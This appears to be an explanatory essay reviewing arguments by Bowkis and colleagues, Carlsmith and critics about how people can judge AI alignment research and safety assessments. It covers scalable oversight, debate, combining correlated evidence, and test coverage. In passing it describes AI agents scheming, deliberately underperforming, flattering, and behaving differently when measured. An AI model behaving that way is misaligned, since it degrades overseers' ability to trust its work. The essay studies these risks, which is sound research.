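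Developers might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could predict every result and still design a bad experiment. Developers might not notice, because to check whether skill at prediction carried over to design, they would have to judge the experiment, and they trained the agent on prediction because they can't do that reliably.

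Some people expect agents to become good at fuzzy tasks as developers train them on more kinds of checkable ones. Models already write well, although no simple rule defines good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers can train for good writing directly because people can usually recognise it. Models' skill at writing is therefore a poor guide to how well they will do tasks on which human judgement fails.

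A related argument is that AI systems that solve old puzzles in physics or biology will have proved that they can do more than produce plausible text, at least when someone can check the answer. That is some evidence about work that is harder to check, but a system might use its ability differently there if a plausible answer earns as much approval as a correct one. Success on checkable problems may also become weaker evidence as models overtake people. Models can learn what a good explanation looks like from the many proofs that mathematicians have published with explanations, but there are no such examples for work beyond human ability.

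Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the change from training to real use, because developers can keep training an agent on data from its actual work. They think researchers need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way to judge hard tasks before they can trust the transfer from easy tasks to hard ones.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

*Scalable oversight* is a group of methods for judging such tasks better. Most divide a judgement into parts that people can check. In a debate, for example, two AI agents argue about a claim and narrow their disagreement until a human judge has to settle only one point. This suits a deductive argument, because a debater can defeat it by finding a single false step.

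An overall safety assessment is not a deductive argument, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that parts of it still require difficult judgement. For example, it might be hard to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Dividing the assessment into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research.

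People also have to combine the parts. In the ten-paper example, a judge could correctly conclude that each paper favours safety by three to one and still arrive at 0.002% instead of 9%. A debater who looked for a false result in any of the papers would find nothing, because the mistake is multiplying the results as if they were independent. Another reader of Griffin's note considers asking a different expert to vouch for each step, such as a leading mathematician for the proofs and engineers for the system's design. The reader wouldn't trust the world's safety to this arrangement, which seems wise, because likewise none of the experts would be responsible for an assumption that several of them share.

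Simpler measures may help a little. Organisers could choose and train judges carefully, or use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They could also record which studies share a dataset, so that anyone who finds a fault in the data knows which results to doubt. One researcher who has built prototypes of such a record had not yet found a version worth using. Bowkis and colleagues expect that improving human judgement alone will not be enough.

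To test these methods, researchers need difficult judgements with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, and measuring whether a method brings the non-experts closer to the right answer. Studies completed after a model's training cutoff could serve the same purpose. In another proposed test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with help from other agents.

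Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification", in which an agent replaces a large body of research with a few new studies that people have time to read closely. This would leave fewer results to combine. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. But if the original papers all depend on a false assumption, new studies that repeat the mistake would score better than ones that correct it.

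### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he sets a lower target. As in Leike's 2022 plan, AI systems would only have to match the best human experts at alignment research, and could then help with superintelligence. People already judge expert research, though imperfectly. They could also keep supervising these systems, so success wouldn't require handing over all responsibility.

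Evaluators can judge the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. Someone who can't follow string theory can still judge a textbook on it partly by its authors' reputation and other physicists' reviews. Carlsmith also gives the example of a detective who believes a long, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent so much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence. Similarly, a code review that catches accidental bugs may be good enough if the reviewer has reason to think the programmer isn't hiding any.

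For AI agents, evidence about the process comes from their behaviour on other tasks and from their internal activity. Suppose people can mark physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They can train an agent on the first level, test it on the second, and use the result to estimate how it will do on the third. Such extrapolation can fail, as when one method from the weak-to-strong experiment worked on mathematics but made performance worse on code. But researchers can repeat the test across many subjects to learn when transfer tends to fail.

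Carlsmith wants automated researchers to run many such experiments, including some that test ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, they could have one AI system argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see which form of debate best leads an uninformed judge to the truth. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. In philosophy, where few large questions have agreed answers, they could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and measure whether a method helps people find them.

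He also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want agents that can do good work in biology or business strategy, and cheating and flattery cause trouble there too. But he notes that mistakes in a safety assessment may be harder to recover from, and that companies might solve the problem too late, or only with more powerful and riskier systems. Carlsmith adds more practical worries, including a shortage of expert examples to learn from and too little time to do the work.

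Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about whether a method that works where somebody knows the answer will also work where nobody does. He accepts that assembling a safety case is partly conceptual work, and he doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new string theory research, even with the task split into many parts. Bowkis and colleagues want some of the same experiments that he does. These experiments should be better at ruling methods out than at proving them adequate. A method that can't help a non-expert judge string theory is unlikely to make a safety assessment reliable, but success with string theory would fall well short of showing that the method works for safety.

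If an agent deliberately underperformed, it would make every measure of its work less informative, because its results on tasks that people can check would no longer reliably indicate what it can do or would do elsewhere.

### Other replies to the argument

One critic thinks that Bowkis and colleagues worry too much about overconfidence and too little about weak evidence. The critic argues that people who know agents produce a lot of careless work will discount it, so millions of AI-written papers might influence them only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main harm would be lost productivity.

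Whether the discount protects anyone depends on how people apply it. If they treat each of the ten papers as favouring safety by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, they would put the risk at about 1.7%, still well below the 9% that allows for the shared assumption. After 30 such papers, they would put it at about 0.0005%, while the better estimate would remain at 9%. Because agents can write papers quickly enough to overcome any fixed discount per paper, people need to limit how much the whole body of work can change their estimate.

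The critic also expects people to stay close to their earlier views, and the example supports this. After reading the ten papers and allowing for the shared assumption, someone who initially put the risk at 10% would lower it to about 1%, and someone who put it at 90% would lower it to about 47%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they could still disagree about whether to release the model.

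Another reader thinks the problem is more fundamental than how people combine results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced mortgage-based investments using correlations estimated from a period when house prices had only risen. Their mathematics was sound, but their valuations were badly wrong once house prices fell, and nobody involved had much incentive to question the choice of data. The reader also cites aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Researchers from outside the engineering teams had to explain how automation was confusing pilots.

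These cases are a good reason to have outsiders examine the assumptions behind an assessment. They also show a limit of the ten-paper calculation, in which the assessors know about the shared assumption and can give it a probability. The assessors could add an allowance for assumptions that nobody has noticed, but they would have little basis for choosing its size. The risk would be about 1% with an allowance of 1% and about 17% with an allowance of 20%.

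An engineer who works on testing AI-controlled machines argues that part of the judgement is easier to supervise than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. In *coverage-driven verification*, engineers list the features of a situation that matter and measure how many combinations of them they have tested. For an audit of an AI agent, the features might be the type of user, the task, the available tools, the length of the session and what the agent could gain by lying. Ten possibilities for each would give 100,000 combinations, and auditors could report how many they had tested.

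That would be more informative than a claim that an audit was broad. However, a reader couldn't tell from the figure whether a simulated situation resembles real use, and one important feature that nobody listed could multiply the number of combinations by ten. The engineer accepts that coverage is never complete, and thinks the hardest remaining cases are those where a model behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

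Some people hope that many AI researchers could together develop a complete theory of alignment, which would replace an assessment pieced together from separate experiments. Bowkis and colleagues agree that combining evidence gets easier when there is less of it, and a single decisive proof would remove most of the difficulty. A computer program could check each step of a formal proof, but somebody would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions describe the model that the company wants to release.
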